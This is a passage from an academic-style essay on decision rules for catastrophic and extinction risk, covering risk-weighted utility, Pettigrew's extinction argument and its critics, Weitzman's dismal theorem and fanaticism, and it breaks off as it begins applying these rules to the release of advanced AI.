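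If the weight stands for later deaths caused by social breakdown, it has an upper limit, because the immediate and later deaths together cannot exceed the population. In a population of 8 billion, 200 million immediate deaths can lead to at most 7.8 billion more, so the weight on each can't be above 40. The limit is 2 for 4 billion immediate deaths, and 1 if everyone dies at once. With α = 1.2, the weight at 200 million deaths is 45.7, which is too high. Counting the suffering of survivors would raise the limit for smaller disasters, but not for extinction, which leaves no survivors. On this reasoning, the weight should rise with N at first and then fall, but with any exponent above 1 it keeps rising. Any future lives lost to extinction would still be counted separately.

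With a simple cap, the weight rises as before until it reaches a chosen maximum. If α = 1.2 and the cap is 10, the weight stops rising at 100,000 deaths. Sunstein's one-in-a-million risk of 200 million deaths then scores 2,000 instead of 9,146, while the coin-flip risk and the certain loss stay at 663 and 577. HSE's disproportion factor is similar, since it rises with the severity of an accident but seldom goes above 10.

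Above the cap, a planner ranks disasters by expected deaths, as with a finite multiplier of 10, but without the sudden jump at the threshold. For anyone who chose a growing weight because they thought extinction should count for more per death than a disaster with a million victims, the cap removes that difference. They could raise the cap to 50 or 95, but they would need a reason other than social breakdown, which cannot justify the higher number.

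### What a death toll leaves out

Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff raised a more basic objection to all these curves in *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents*. They argued that the number of deaths is a poor guide to an accident's effect on society, so no function of N will predict that effect well. A train crash can kill many people and change little outside their families, because people understand trains and don't take the crash as a sign of worse to come. The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 killed nobody at the time, so N^α is zero for any positive α, but it led to much stricter regulation and helped bring construction of new American reactors almost to a halt.

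In their view, much of an accident's impact comes from what it signals about the future. A small accident can matter more than a large one if it reveals that a technology is more dangerous than people thought and the large one reveals nothing. This is a strong objection to using α to forecast public reactions, but a weaker one to using α to describe how bad the deaths are, since public alarm may be out of proportion to the danger. Still, some of the reaction is real harm, such as lost investment and trust, and some is useful learning that prevents later accidents. An analyst can count both without putting any weight on N.

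## Weighting the worst outcomes by rank

A decision-maker can also give bad outcomes extra weight based on their rank, without using a death toll or a threshold. In risk-weighted expected utility theory, which the philosopher Lara Buchak developed, an outcome's weight depends on its probability and on how it ranks among the choice's possible outcomes. The worst outcome of a risky choice gets more weight than its probability alone would give it, whether that outcome is human extinction or a minor harm such as a missed train.

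### How the weights work

In *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, Buchak (2019) imagines someone choosing between law school and music school. Success as a musician has a utility of 10, success as a lawyer 1, and failure at either 0. The chance of success is 99% in law and 10% in music. Expected utility is 0.99 for law and 1 for music, so an expected utility maximiser would choose music school. Buchak thinks law school is also a reasonable choice, because people can differ over how much of a safe, decent prospect to give up for a small chance of something wonderful. A risk function, r, describes how each person makes this trade-off.

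To apply it, list a choice's possible outcomes from worst to best. The weight on each is

r(probability of this outcome or better) − r(probability of something better)

The score is the sum of each utility multiplied by its weight. Easwaran (2026) points out in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility* that rank enters through the last term, the chance of a strictly better outcome. The function r rises from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1, so the weights add up to 1. If r(p) = p, each weight equals the probability of its outcome and the theory reduces to expected utility.

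A risk-averse person might have r(p) = p². Success in law then gets a weight of 0.99², or 0.9801, and failure gets the remaining 0.0199, so law school scores 0.9801. Success in music gets a weight of 0.1², or 0.01, so music school scores 0.1, far below law school.

Some of the support for the theory comes from a puzzle that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. A lottery has 100 tickets, and the prizes are in millions of dollars:

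| Gamble | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 1 |

People tend to prefer B to A, but C to D. No expected utility maximiser can have both preferences, because the first 89 tickets make no difference to either choice and, on the other eleven, A is identical to C and B to D. With r(p) = p² and the square root of the prize as its utility, A scores 0.992 against 1 for B, and C scores 0.022 against 0.012 for D, so the theory allows both preferences. The preferences don't prove the theory, though. The decision theorist Howard Raiffa suggested that people may want to avoid the regret of passing up a certain million and getting nothing, and expected utility theory can account for that if the analyst includes regret in the utilities.

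### Why the extra weight is about double

When r(p) = p², a worst outcome with probability p gets a weight of 1 − (1 − p)², or 2p − p². For small p, this is just under double the probability, so a 1% chance of the worst outcome gets a weight of 1.99%.

If each death lowers utility by 1, Sunstein's one-in-a-million risk of 200 million deaths scores 400, the coin-flip risk 300 and the certain loss 200. The ranking is catastrophe-averse, but the extra weight doesn't depend on how many people die. If the one-in-a-million disaster killed 8 billion people instead, its score would be 16,000, which is still double its expected harm. For unlikely disasters, the rule works almost like a fixed multiplier of 2 with no threshold.

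The multiplier depends on the risk function. If r(p) is p to the power k, a very unlikely worst outcome gets about k times the weight that its probability alone would give it. Buchak suggests that caring five times as much about the worse half of the possible outcomes as about the better half is close to the limit of what is reasonable, which corresponds to a k of about 2.6. Even very cautious people would then multiply a small risk of the worst outcome by less than three, far below the multiplier of 10 in the earlier examples.

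Rank weighting also matters less when a choice is repeated many times. Offered $4 for certain or a coin toss for $10, someone with r(p) = p² takes the $4, because the toss scores only 2.5. Over a thousand such choices, the tosses will almost surely average close to $5, so the same person should take the tosses. Buchak therefore recommends judging a whole series of choices together. A regulator who approves many small, independent projects would end up close to expected harm, but nobody can average out a risk of extinction.

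### When something worse is possible

Extinction gets the full extra weight only if it is the worst possible outcome. With r(p) = p², an outcome with probability q gets a weight of q × (2 − 2w − q), where w is the chance of something worse. For a 1% chance of extinction, this gives:

| Chance of something worse | Weight on extinction |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.99% |
| 1 in 10 million | 1.99% |
| 10% | 1.79% |
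| 50% | 0.99% |
| 90% | 0.19% |

A remote chance of an outcome worse than extinction barely changes the weight on extinction. Extinction loses its extra weight only when worse outcomes have a probability of about one half. But the worse outcome also gets extra weight, and if it is bad enough, it can determine the decision even when it is extremely unlikely.

### Pettigrew's argument

Longtermists think securing a long and good future is the most urgent priority. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew (2022) accepts their values for the sake of argument and asks what follows if they are risk-averse. In Pettigrew's model, a donor chooses between two invented charities. The Happy Future Fund lowers the chance of extinction in the next century by one in 100,000. The Quiet End Foundation raises it by the same amount, by peaceful and painless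 means. The chances of the other futures shift in proportion.

One unit of value is a year of an extraordinarily happy life. In the best future, 10 billion people live such lives for a billion years, which comes to 10^19 units. In the worst, the same number of people suffer for the same length of time, and Pettigrew assumes that this is as bad as the best future is good. The weights below use r(p) = p².

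| Future | Value | Probability | Weight | Value × probability | Value × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10^19 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 billion | 100 trillion | 1 billion |
| Middling | 10^11 | about 99% | about 98% | 99 billion | 98 billion |
| Extinction within a century | 10^4 | 1% | 1.99% | 100 | 199 |
| Long and miserable | −10^19 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 5 million | −1 trillion | −2 trillion |

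The expected value of the future is about 99 trillion, and the Happy Future Fund raises it by about a billion. The risk-weighted value is about −1.9 trillion, and the Quiet End Foundation raises it by about 18 million. The reversal comes mainly from the weight on the long happy future, which falls by a factor of 100,000, while the weight on misery only doubles. The weight on extinction also nearly doubles, but extinction's value is so close to zero that this makes no difference.

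Pettigrew's argument has four premises:

1. The morally right choice is the one that the correct theory of choice recommends, given the right values, probabilities and attitude to risk.
2. The correct theory is risk-weighted expected utility.
3. Morality supplies the values, while the person choosing supplies the probabilities and the attitude to risk, as long as both are reasonable.
4. As things stand, a moderately risk-averse person gets the highest score by making extinction more likely.

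So a moderately risk-averse person should give to the Quiet End Foundation. In a stronger version of the argument, premise 3 combines the risk attitudes of everyone the choice might affect, giving more weight to the cautious. Since most people are risk-averse, Pettigrew thinks the conclusion then plausibly applies to everybody, including people who like taking risks.

"Moderately" here means a power of about 1.5. Someone with that attitude values a 50% chance of seeing 100 new species of bird about as much as seeing 35 for certain. Pettigrew found that, at that power or above, the result holds whatever the initial chance of extinction. The result is more sensitive to the value of the long happy future, which art and science might raise without their absence making a miserable future worse. Tripling that value reverses the result at a power of 1.5, but at 1.6 the result still holds after an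 eightfold increase.

It also depends heavily on how unlikely the long happy future is. Suppose that future has a 2% chance and the miserable one 0.02%, which keeps Pettigrew's ratio of a hundred to one. Preventing extinction then raises the score even with r(p) = p². With r(p) = p^1.5, it raises the score whenever the chance of the long happy future is above about one in 10,000. A longtermist who thinks that future is more likely than it is in the model can therefore be quite risk-averse and still want to prevent extinction.

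Pettigrew does not urge anyone to change their donations, and admits not knowing what overall conclusion to draw. Someone who finds the recommendation absurd can reject the longtermist's values or the theory of choice. Most published replies instead object to the use of other people's attitudes to risk, or dispute the claim that hastening extinction would help.

### Deferring to other people's attitudes to risk

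Buchak thinks that when people choose for someone whose attitude to risk they don't know, they should assume the most cautious attitude that is reasonable. Mogensen (2022) recounts one of Buchak's examples in a draft of *Respect for others’ risk attitudes and the long-run future*. An acquaintance has either a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would cure a spasm but make a pulled muscle intensely painful, while ice would leave mild or moderate pain either way. Buchak would apply ice unless a pulled muscle was very unlikely. Since nobody knows how future people feel about risk, Buchak concludes that climate policy should accept high costs to reduce even a fairly small risk of disaster.

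Pettigrew finds this default too strict, because a one-in-a-million chance that somebody is extremely cautious would rule out a gamble on their behalf. Averaging people's attitudes, with more weight on the cautious ones, avoids this problem. In Pettigrew's example, the leader of eight roped hikers must decide, without consulting the others, whether to attempt a dangerous stretch. Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back, even though five of the eight would go on and only three would not.

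Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, agree that many people will share this intuition but think a more natural explanation is that the leader should not expose people to a serious risk of harm without their consent. This also explains why a surgeon may perform a risky but worthwhile operation on a patient who has agreed to it, without first finding out how cautious the patient is. And if an attitude to risk is only a personal judgement about how to pursue one's goals, as Buchak holds, they see little reason to adopt it when looking after somebody's interests. They say legal proxies and elected representatives may be exceptions, so the objection is weaker against governments than against private donors.

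Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others’ risk attitudes and the long-run future*, argues that even people who accept a duty of deference cannot use it as Pettigrew does. The 2022 draft has the simplest example. Afryea and Beom-seok each have a welfare of 5. A coin toss would raise one of them to 11 and lower the other to 0. Both have r(p) = p², so each values the toss at 0.25 × 11, or 2.75, and would refuse it. Pettigrew's method adds up everybody's welfare before applying the risk function. The total is certain to be 11 with the toss and 10 without it, so the method chooses the toss that both would refuse, although it is supposed to respect their attitudes to risk.

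In *Utilitarianism and risk* (2023), Pettigrew replies that only the attitude to risk, not the choice itself, needs justifying to the people affected. Utilitarians value total welfare, but their theory doesn't specify how much risk to take in pursuing it. Afryea and Beom-seok were each thinking of their own welfare, so they were solving a different problem.

This makes the method consistent but does little to show respect for the pair. Because the toss is certain to raise the total, it counts as an improvement under every risk function, however cautious or reckless, so the pair's own attitude to risk makes no difference. Mogensen adds that someone who cares only about good outcomes has no reason to favour the attitudes of the people affected over any other reasonable attitude. The reason would have to come from a separate duty of respect, which seems to favour leaving the pair as they are.

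### People who may never exist

Pettigrew could instead calculate each person's risk-weighted welfare first and then add up the results. That would respect Afryea and Beom-seok, but Mogensen argues that it fails for future generations. Most future people will exist in only some possible futures, and in the others they have no level of welfare to put into the formula. Some philosophers set their welfare at zero in those futures, which would solve the problem, but Mogensen finds it incredible that people who never exist have any level of welfare. Counting only people who are certain to exist also avoids the problem, but leaves out nearly everyone in the distant future.

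A more promising repair is to treat each possible population separately. The planner adds up its members' risk-weighted welfare on the assumption that this population exists, then applies the risk function again across the populations. Mogensen tests this rule on three equally likely states of the world:

| Person | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afryea | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| Beom-seok | never exists | 0 | 10 |
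| Csaba | 0 | 0 | never exists |

With r(p) = p², this gamble scores 6.67. Now suppose that Csaba also exists in state 3, with a welfare of 1, and nothing else changes. States 2 and 3 now contain the same three people, so the rule treats them as one population. It discounts for risk once inside that population and again across populations. The score falls to 4.56, even though the change adds a life worth living and makes no one worse off. Mogensen knows of no other principle that respects people's attitudes to risk and gives acceptable results when the population can vary.

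Kowalczyk and Venkatesh find a related problem that arises because today's choices affect who will exist and what they will be like. Suppose a couple can have a child now, whose life is equally likely to be very happy or very unhappy, or a different child in ten years, whose life is certain to be satisfactory. The earlier child would grow up cautious and the later one would love risk. If the couple have the earlier child, that child's caution implies that they should have waited, but if they wait, the later child's love of risk implies that they should have had the earlier child.

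The couple could judge each option only by the risk attitude of the child it would produce. But suppose the gamble is the same wherever they live, a suburb would make any child slightly happier, and a city would make the child love risk. A child who loves risk values the gamble more highly, so under this rule the couple should choose the city, even though the child would be slightly less happy there however the gamble turns out. Pettigrew had suggested that deference still gives a clear answer if every possible population would reject the gamble. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh doubt that every possible population would be risk-averse, and note that the same puzzles arise if some are merely more cautious than others.

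### Whether extinction would reduce the risk of misery

These objections to deference don't affect a risk-averse longtermist who uses their own attitude to risk. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh answer that person separately, arguing that someone who fears a long miserable future should work on preventing it directly, for example by reducing the danger of permanent totalitarianism. Whatever one's attitude to risk, turning a possible miserable future into a middling or happy one is better than turning it into extinction.

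Pettigrew's own numbers support them. Raising the chance of extinction by one in 100,000 lowers the chance of a long miserable future by only about one in a trillion, because that future was already so unlikely. A donor who could lower that chance by the same amount directly would do at least as well without making extinction more likely. Pettigrew also found that the case for the Quiet End Foundation weakens if both charities spend some of their money on improving life for whoever is alive in the future. With r(p) = p^1.5, a small improvement is then enough to make the Happy Future Fund the better choice, though r(p) = p² requires a much larger one.

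Hastening extinction might make misery more likely. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh doubt that everyone would agree to stop having children, so any realistic attempt would probably involve war, engineered disease, runaway climate change or dangerous AI, each of which could leave survivors in a worse world. Pettigrew avoids this problem in the model by stipulating that the Quiet End Foundation is peaceful and lowers the chance of every other future by the same proportion.

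### Listing the outcomes before choosing the weight

The advice from a rank-based weight can depend on a single, very unlikely outcome. If an analyst left the long miserable future out of Pettigrew's model and gave its one-in-10-million chance to the middling future, extinction would be the worst outcome on the list. With r(p) = p², a donation to the Happy Future Fund would then raise the score by about 2 million, whereas it lowers the score by about 18 million when the miserable future is included. So an analyst who chooses a cautious risk function to protect humanity from extinction can't know whether it will do that until the list of outcomes is complete.

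Kowalczyk and Venkatesh use an example about two inhabited planets to show that adding a middling outcome can also change the answer. Civilisations everywhere have a 30% chance of becoming dystopias, worth −100 per planet, and a 70% chance of becoming utopias, worth 100. An extinct planet is worth 0. With r(p) = p², the gamble on one planet scores −2, so humanity prefers extinction. If humanity goes extinct now, the other planet still faces the gamble, and the total score is −2. If humanity waits, there is a 50% chance that it develops the means to prevent civilisation on the other planet too, which would leave both planets empty.

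Waiting halves the chance of a dystopia, from 30% to 15%, but lowers the score to −15.5. It adds a middling outcome, two empty planets, which reduces the weight on utopia from 49% to about 12% but the weight on dystopia only from 51% to about 28%. Someone who only wanted to prevent terrible suffering would wait. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh leave open whether this is a good enough reason to reject the theory.

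Fixed weights can lead to the same reversal once the list includes outcomes worse than extinction. With Pettigrew's values and probabilities, a multiplier of a little over 100 on the long miserable future is enough to favour the Quiet End Foundation. A planner who gave absolute priority to avoiding that future, even over survival, would have to hasten extinction to reduce that future's probability by one in a trillion. Formulas that count only deaths never favour hastening extinction, because they leave out misery that kills nobody.

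## Very small and unknown probabilities

In Pettigrew's model, a future with a one-in-10-million chance decides which charity a cautious donor should support. Fixed and growing weights can also let a very unlikely outcome settle a decision. Suppose a project has a small chance of killing all 8 billion people. At $8 million for each point of the score, a government should pay up to the following sums to remove that chance:

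| Chance of extinction | No extra weight | Fixed weight (k = 10) | Magnitude-based weight (α = 1.2) | Absolute priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | $64 billion | $640 billion | $6.1 trillion | any sum |
| 1 in a billion | $64 million | $640 million | $6.1 billion | any sum |
| 1 in a trillion | $64,000 | $640,000 | $6.1 million | any sum |

With a finite weight, whether fixed or growing, the sum shrinks in proportion to the probability, while under absolute priority it never shrinks. But most hazards have many possible death tolls, with the larger ones less likely, and a growing weight can rise faster than the probability falls as the toll increases.

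### When the weighted total becomes infinite

Suppose a certain kind of disaster always kills at least one person, and the chance that it kills more than N people is N^(−β). The larger β (beta) is, the rarer the big disasters are. With β = 1.1, the chance of more than 100 deaths is about 1 in 160, and the chance of more than a million is about 1 in 4 million. Whether the weighted total is finite depends on how α compares with β:

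1. Sort the possible death tolls into tenfold bands: 1 to 10, 10 to 100, 100 to 1,000 and so on.
2. Each band is 10^β times less likely than the band below it.
3. Each outcome in it scores 10^α times as much as the matching outcome in the band below.
4. Each band therefore adds 10^(α − β) times as much to the total as the band below.
5. If α is below β, the additions shrink and the total is finite. If α equals β, every band adds the same amount, and if α is above β, each band adds more than the last. In both cases the total is infinite.

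When the total is finite, it equals β/(β − α). With β = 1.1 and no extra weight (α = 1), the expected number of deaths per disaster is 11. With α = 1.2, each band adds about 26% more than the one below, so the total is infinite. A fixed weight cannot make a finite total infinite, because it multiplies the total by at most k. If β were 1 or less, even the unweighted expected harm would be infinite.

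No disaster can kill more people than are alive. The next table compares the totals for β = 1.1 with and without capping the death toll at 8 billion, the whole population.

| Weight | No cap | Cap at 8 billion deaths |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 10 |
| Fixed (k = 10, T = one million) | 36 | 26 |
| α = 1.2 | infinite | 106 |
| α = 2 | infinite | 1.8 billion |

The cap makes every total finite, but the largest disasters still have a lot of influence. With α = 1.2, disasters that kill more than 800 million people contribute about 30% of the capped total, although their combined chance is about one in 6 billion. Without extra weight, they contribute about 4%. The cap also depends on whether lost future lives count as deaths. If a planner counted them and raised the cap to 10^58, the total for α = 1.2 would rise from 106 to about 7.6 million, while plain expected harm would rise only from 10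 to 11.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

*On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) describes a stronger version of this problem, in which the totals are infinite. The paper measures harm by lost consumption instead of deaths. The extra weight comes from the curvature of the utility function, since a little more consumption is worth far more to people who have almost nothing. With the curvature Weitzman takes as plausible, halving consumption makes an extra unit worth four times as much.

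If consumption halves x times, an extra unit is worth 4^x times as much. Weitzman argues that the probability of such a fall shrinks only as a power of x, and 4^x eventually outgrows any power. Suppose the probability is x^(−10), which falls very steeply. At 10 halvings, the probability times the value is about 0.0001, but at 50 halvings it is about 13 trillion. The total for deaths is finite as long as α stays below β, but here no exponent is large enough to make the total finite, so the expected value of an extra unit of future consumption is infinite. Weitzman calls this the dismal theorem.

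The probabilities fall so slowly because nobody knows exactly how uncertain the future is. If losses followed a bell curve and analysts knew its spread, extreme losses would be so improbable that the total would be finite. But analysts have to estimate the spread from limited data. If they allow for it being larger than they think, the tail of the curve falls only as a power of the loss. More data makes the tail fall faster, but no finite amount restores the bell curve. Weitzman roughly estimated that a doubling of greenhouse gases had a 5% chance of eventually causing more than 10°C of warming and a 1% chance of causing more than 20°C.

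Weitzman keeps the result finite by setting a floor on consumption, below which civilisation as we know it ends. The floor depends on how much consumption people would give up to make that less likely. If they value survival at 1,000 times their current consumption, they should give up about 83% of their consumption to remove a 0.5% chance of civilisation ending. If they value it at 100 times, which is roughly the usual value of a statistical life, they should give up 33%.

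### Nordhaus's objections

The economist William Nordhaus replied within months. He concluded in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, and he set out several objections in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010).

Nordhaus objects that Weitzman's utility function makes zero consumption infinitely bad. A society that accepted this would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision were 10^(−1,000,000). Nordhaus would instead treat the loss of all consumption as extremely but finitely bad, since societies do tolerate tiny risks of ruin when prevention is extremely expensive.

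Nordhaus also points out that the theorem doesn't include policy choices. A government has to compare what happens if it acts with what happens if it doesn't. If nothing could stop the very largest asteroids, the risk of a collision with one would be no reason to choose one asteroid policy over another, however bad the collision would be.

Another objection is that large falls in consumption may become rare too quickly for the theorem to apply. In Nordhaus's simplified model, the total is finite if the utility curvature is below β, which here describes how quickly such falls become rare. Nordhaus estimated exponents of about 2.3 to 4.5 from past collapses in countries' output and consumption. Using 3 as an example, he concluded that the theorem would need a curvature of at least 4, more than economists usually observe. However, the estimates seem to be values of β itself, so a curvature of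 3 would be enough. Weitzman's value of 2 is still below 3, but it is close to the lowest estimate of 2.3, which has a margin of error of about 0.4. The collapses also all happened in single countries while the rest of the world carried on.

Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, accepted that nobody would pay an infinite amount, but argued that any cap leaves a large number that depends on obscure details of how the analyst set it. The jump from 33% to 83% of consumption supports this. Nordhaus had also suggested that people could learn as the climate changed and change course. Weitzman doubted that they would have time, because about 35% of any added carbon dioxide is still in the air after a century and about 20% after a thousand years.

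Nordhaus has the stronger argument about the theorem as stated, because extinction is a finite loss. But Weitzman's reply still applies to anyone who uses a large α with a cap, since the choice of cap may affect the result more than all the evidence about more likely disasters.

### Letting tiny chances decide

Suppose a stranger threatens to kill N people by magic unless a passer-by hands over $10. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of eternal bliss is reason enough to try to believe in God. A natural defence is to believe the stranger less as the threat grows. Say the passer-by assigns a probability of one in a trillion to a threat against one person, and a probability N times smaller to a threat against N people. The expected harm is then a trillionth of a death whatever N is, and a multiplier of 10 raises it to ten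 trillionths at most. With α = 1.2, the score grows with N, and a threat against 10^60 people scores as much as one certain death, worth $8 million. The score stays bounded only if the probability falls at least as fast as N^(−1.2). Under absolute priority, the passer-by must pay whenever the threatened deaths are enough to count as a catastrophe and paying makes them even slightly less likely.

If the harm were infinite, every option would look infinitely bad, as the doctor's three drugs did. Even cutting emissions might conceivably cause a depression, then militarist governments and a nuclear war. Rendall (2017) answers in *Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk* that extinction would be an enormous but finite loss, so probabilities still matter. Raising emissions is much more likely to impoverish the world permanently than cutting them is, so there is a reason to cut them.

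A finite loss can still dominate a decision if it is large enough. Philosophers call a theory fanatical if it implies that we should give up any sure benefit for a tiny chance of a sufficiently large one. Plain expected harm is fanatical, and extra weight only reduces how large the loss must be. To outweigh 1,000 certain deaths, a one-in-a-billion risk would have to involve more than a trillion deaths with no extra weight, 100 billion with k = 10, or about 32 billion with α = 1.2. All three figures are greater than the number of people alive.

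Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas argue that fanaticism is hard to avoid. Their argument, which *Some thoughts on fanaticism* discusses in terms of rewards, also works for harms. A 99.9% chance of 10,000 deaths is worse than 1,000 certain deaths. If we keep multiplying the deaths by ten and the probability by 0.999, each gamble seems worse than the one before, but after about 20,700 steps the probability is down to one in a billion. Anyone who denies that the last gamble is worse than the 1,000 certain deaths must either say that at some step a tiny fall in probability outweighs any increase in deaths, or accept circular preferences.

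This series requires that harms can grow without limit. Starting from 1,000 deaths, the harm exceeds the world's population after seven steps, with the probability still above 99%. Even if 10^58 future lives were at stake, the series could have only 55 steps. Someone who thinks there is a limit to how bad an outcome can be doesn't have to follow the series to its end.

Hayden Wilkinson argued in a 2022 defence of fanaticism that people who reject it must either be absurdly sensitive to small changes in probability or let their ranking of two options change when every outcome grows by the same factor. A fixed weight can already change rankings in this way. With k = 10 and T = one million, 60,000 certain deaths score 60,000 and a 50% chance of 110,000 deaths scores 55,000. If every toll is ten times larger, the certain deaths score 600,000 and the gamble scores 5.5 million, so the ranking reverses.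 A magnitude-based weight never causes such a reversal, but without a cap it is fanatical.

### Negligible-risk thresholds

One remedy is to ignore any probability below a certain level. Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed this in 1714 to deal with a game whose expected winnings are infinite. Regulators often call risks below such a level de minimis.

A threshold makes the weighted total finite. With β = 1.1 and α = 1.2, ignoring the part of the curve below a one-in-a-million chance removes every disaster with more than about 285,000 deaths and leaves a total of 28. Lowering the threshold to one in a billion raises the total to 61. With α = 2, the same change multiplies the total by almost 300. Weitzman calls such cut-offs arbitrary, and they remove the largest disasters, which the growing weight is meant to emphasise.

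Absolute priority seems to need some threshold. Before the physics laboratory CERN started its Large Hadron Collider in 2008, critics warned that it might create a black hole and end humanity. CERN's safety review answered that the same kind of collisions had already happened many times in nature. Some critics went to court, but their claims were dismissed. Stefánsson agrees that the experiment was justified but doubts that anyone could be 100% certain it was safe. The arguments of Otto Rössler, a biochemist and one of the most vocal critics, were almost certainly mistaken, but they should perhaps have raised people's estimates of the risk very slightly. Under absolute priority, any increase would have been enough to stop the collider, whatever physicists hoped to learn from it.

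CERN could have treated the risk as negligible if its probability was below some threshold. Suppose the threshold is one in a billion and the officials' estimate is just below it. Then a second professor agrees with Rössler, and the estimate rises to just above the threshold. Absolute priority now forbids the experiment, so a trivial change in probability has taken the risk from being ignored to outweighing any benefit.

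Making the threshold vague leads to cycles or paralysis, as it did with patient numbers. Stefánsson imagines God repeatedly offering a government a larger economy in return for a tiny increase in the chance of extinction. If no single increase turns a negligible risk into a serious one, the government accepts every offer. Eventually the risk is plainly serious, and absolute priority requires the government to prefer its starting point.

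A finite weight makes the threshold less drastic. With k = 10, a government should pay nothing to prevent extinction if the probability is just below one in a billion, and up to $640 million if it is just above. The philosopher Bradley Monton would discount small probabilities gradually to zero, which removes that jump. Gradual discounting doesn't help under absolute priority, because any probability that still counts is decisive.

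Ignoring small probabilities can also make a planner change course for no good reason. Suppose a planner ignores any risk below one in a million and signs a contract to run a project if a preliminary test succeeds. The test has a 1% chance of success, and the project would then have a one-in-50,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. At signing, the overall risk is one in 5 million, so the planner ignores it. If the test succeeds, the risk rises far above the threshold, and the planner pays to cancel a contract it could have refused for free. The philosopher Petra Kosonen has argued that people who ignore small probabilities can be exploited through such sequences of choices.

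### Many small risks

Small risks also add up. Driving 500 miles carries roughly a one-in-a-million chance of death, so a single mile carries about one in 500 million. A driver who considered each mile separately and ignored risks that small would never wear a seatbelt, although the lifetime chance of dying in a car crash is about 1 in 100. Regulators can make the same mistake if they ignore risks below one in a million. If 10,000 chemicals each have a 0.9-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe, these regulators would ignore all of them, although together they carry a risk of almost 0.9%.

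*Some thoughts on fanaticism* recommends adding up repeated risks before deciding whether to ignore them. That works for seatbelts, because one person makes all the choices. It is harder for a chemicals regulator, who would have to remember every past decision and foresee every future one, as Stefánsson observes. It is also unclear whether a company should add its competitors' risks to its own, and the same question arises for repeated releases of AI systems. Plain expected harm avoids the problem because it counts each small risk in proportion to its probability from the start. A finite weight also avoids it, as long as the planner doesn't ignore small probabilities.

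### Probabilities nobody can state

So far the probabilities have been small but known. Experts often disagree about how small a probability is, and the simplest response is to average their estimates. Rendall gives the example of a homeowner with two advisers. One puts the yearly chance of a fire at 1 in 10,000, the other at 1 in 1,000, and the homeowner is 60% confident that the first is right. The weighted average is 0.6 × 0.0001 + 0.4 × 0.001, or 0.00046. Insurance that would be worth $500,000 after a fire is then worth $230 a year, so the homeowner should buy it for $200 a year, even though it would be worth only $50 on the more credible adviser's estimate.

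The economist Frank Knight argued in 1921 that some uncertainty cannot be measured. In these cases, now called Knightian uncertainty, people can list the possible outcomes but cannot give them probabilities. Sunstein accepts that such cases exist but thinks they are rare, because regulators can usually give at least a range. A range may be enough to make a decision. If a rule costs $100 million and its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion, a regulator should adopt it even without knowing where in that range the benefits fall.

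A planner can use the same method to see whether extra weight matters. Suppose a technology would bring $8 billion in benefits but might cause human extinction. At $8 million per life, it is worth having only if the chance of extinction is below 1 in 8 million. With k = 10 the limit is 1 in 80 million, and with α = 1.2 it is about 1 in 765 million. If every credible estimate is above 1 in 8 million, the planner should reject the technology with or without extra weight. If the estimates run from one in a billion to one in a thousand, neither form of weight settles whether to accept the technology.

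When there isn't even a useful range of probabilities, some philosophers recommend maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Stephen Gardiner imagines a choice between one option that brings either $100 or a gunshot and another that brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Maximin favours the second option. Following John Rawls, Gardiner restricts the rule to cases where there are no reliable probabilities, the possible gains matter little and the worst outcome is unacceptable. He also requires the threat to be realistic.

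Sunstein objects that real precautions are usually expensive. A society facing a thousand possible catastrophes might spend everything on the first few and have nothing left for serious harms that have a 90% chance of happening. He would therefore ask how much worse one option's worst case is than the other's, and how much people would lose by avoiding it. Regulators can often answer both questions roughly without probabilities. On this approach, maximin is reasonable when the precaution is cheap, but there is no fixed rule for the hard cases.

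### Peterson's argument against the precautionary principle

Defenders of the precautionary principle often say it is meant for situations like these. In 2006 Peterson argued that no exact version of it could serve as a decision rule, because each conflicts with something else a reasonable person would accept. Stewart restates two of Peterson's proofs and extends them.

One proof concerns a rule that ranks options only by their chance of catastrophe, so that two options with the same chance count as equally good. Suppose two vaccines each have a 1% chance of catastrophe. The first has a 60% chance of a poor result and a 39% chance of a good one, and the second has those two figures reversed. By this rule, the vaccines are equally good, but anyone would choose the second. The proof doesn't apply to absolute priority, which uses ordinary benefits to break ties.

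Peterson's other proof concerns a more modest rule, which rejects an option only when it is sufficiently more likely than another to be catastrophic. The rule conflicts with the idea that some change in the chance of catastrophe would exactly offset a change in the chances of ordinary outcomes. Thomas Boyer-Kassem objected that this idea assumes people can compare catastrophes with ordinary outcomes, and Daniel Steel objected that nobody could say which changes would offset each other.

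Stewart's version of the proof, discussed under absolute priority, does not require exact offsetting or a complete ranking of outcomes. It also allows for deep uncertainty, because it counts one event as more likely than another only if every probability estimate under consideration agrees. If engineers disagree about which of two dams is more likely to collapse, the precautionary rule provides no guidance about them. But the contradiction remains if the estimates agree about even one pair of options in which the more dangerous one is still acceptable, so a defender of the rule cannot avoid it by pointing out that some probabilities are unknown.

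## Whether extra weight should apply to deploying advanced AI

A company about to release an advanced AI system can rarely say how likely the system is to cause a catastrophe, and delaying the release can also lead to deaths. An invented case with exact numbers shows what each kind of extra weight would require. Suppose that releasing a system now, rather than after more safety work, adds a 0.1% chance of killing all 8 billion people. The system would also speed up medical research, so if the company waits, some people will die whom an earlier release would have saved.

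### One release under every rule

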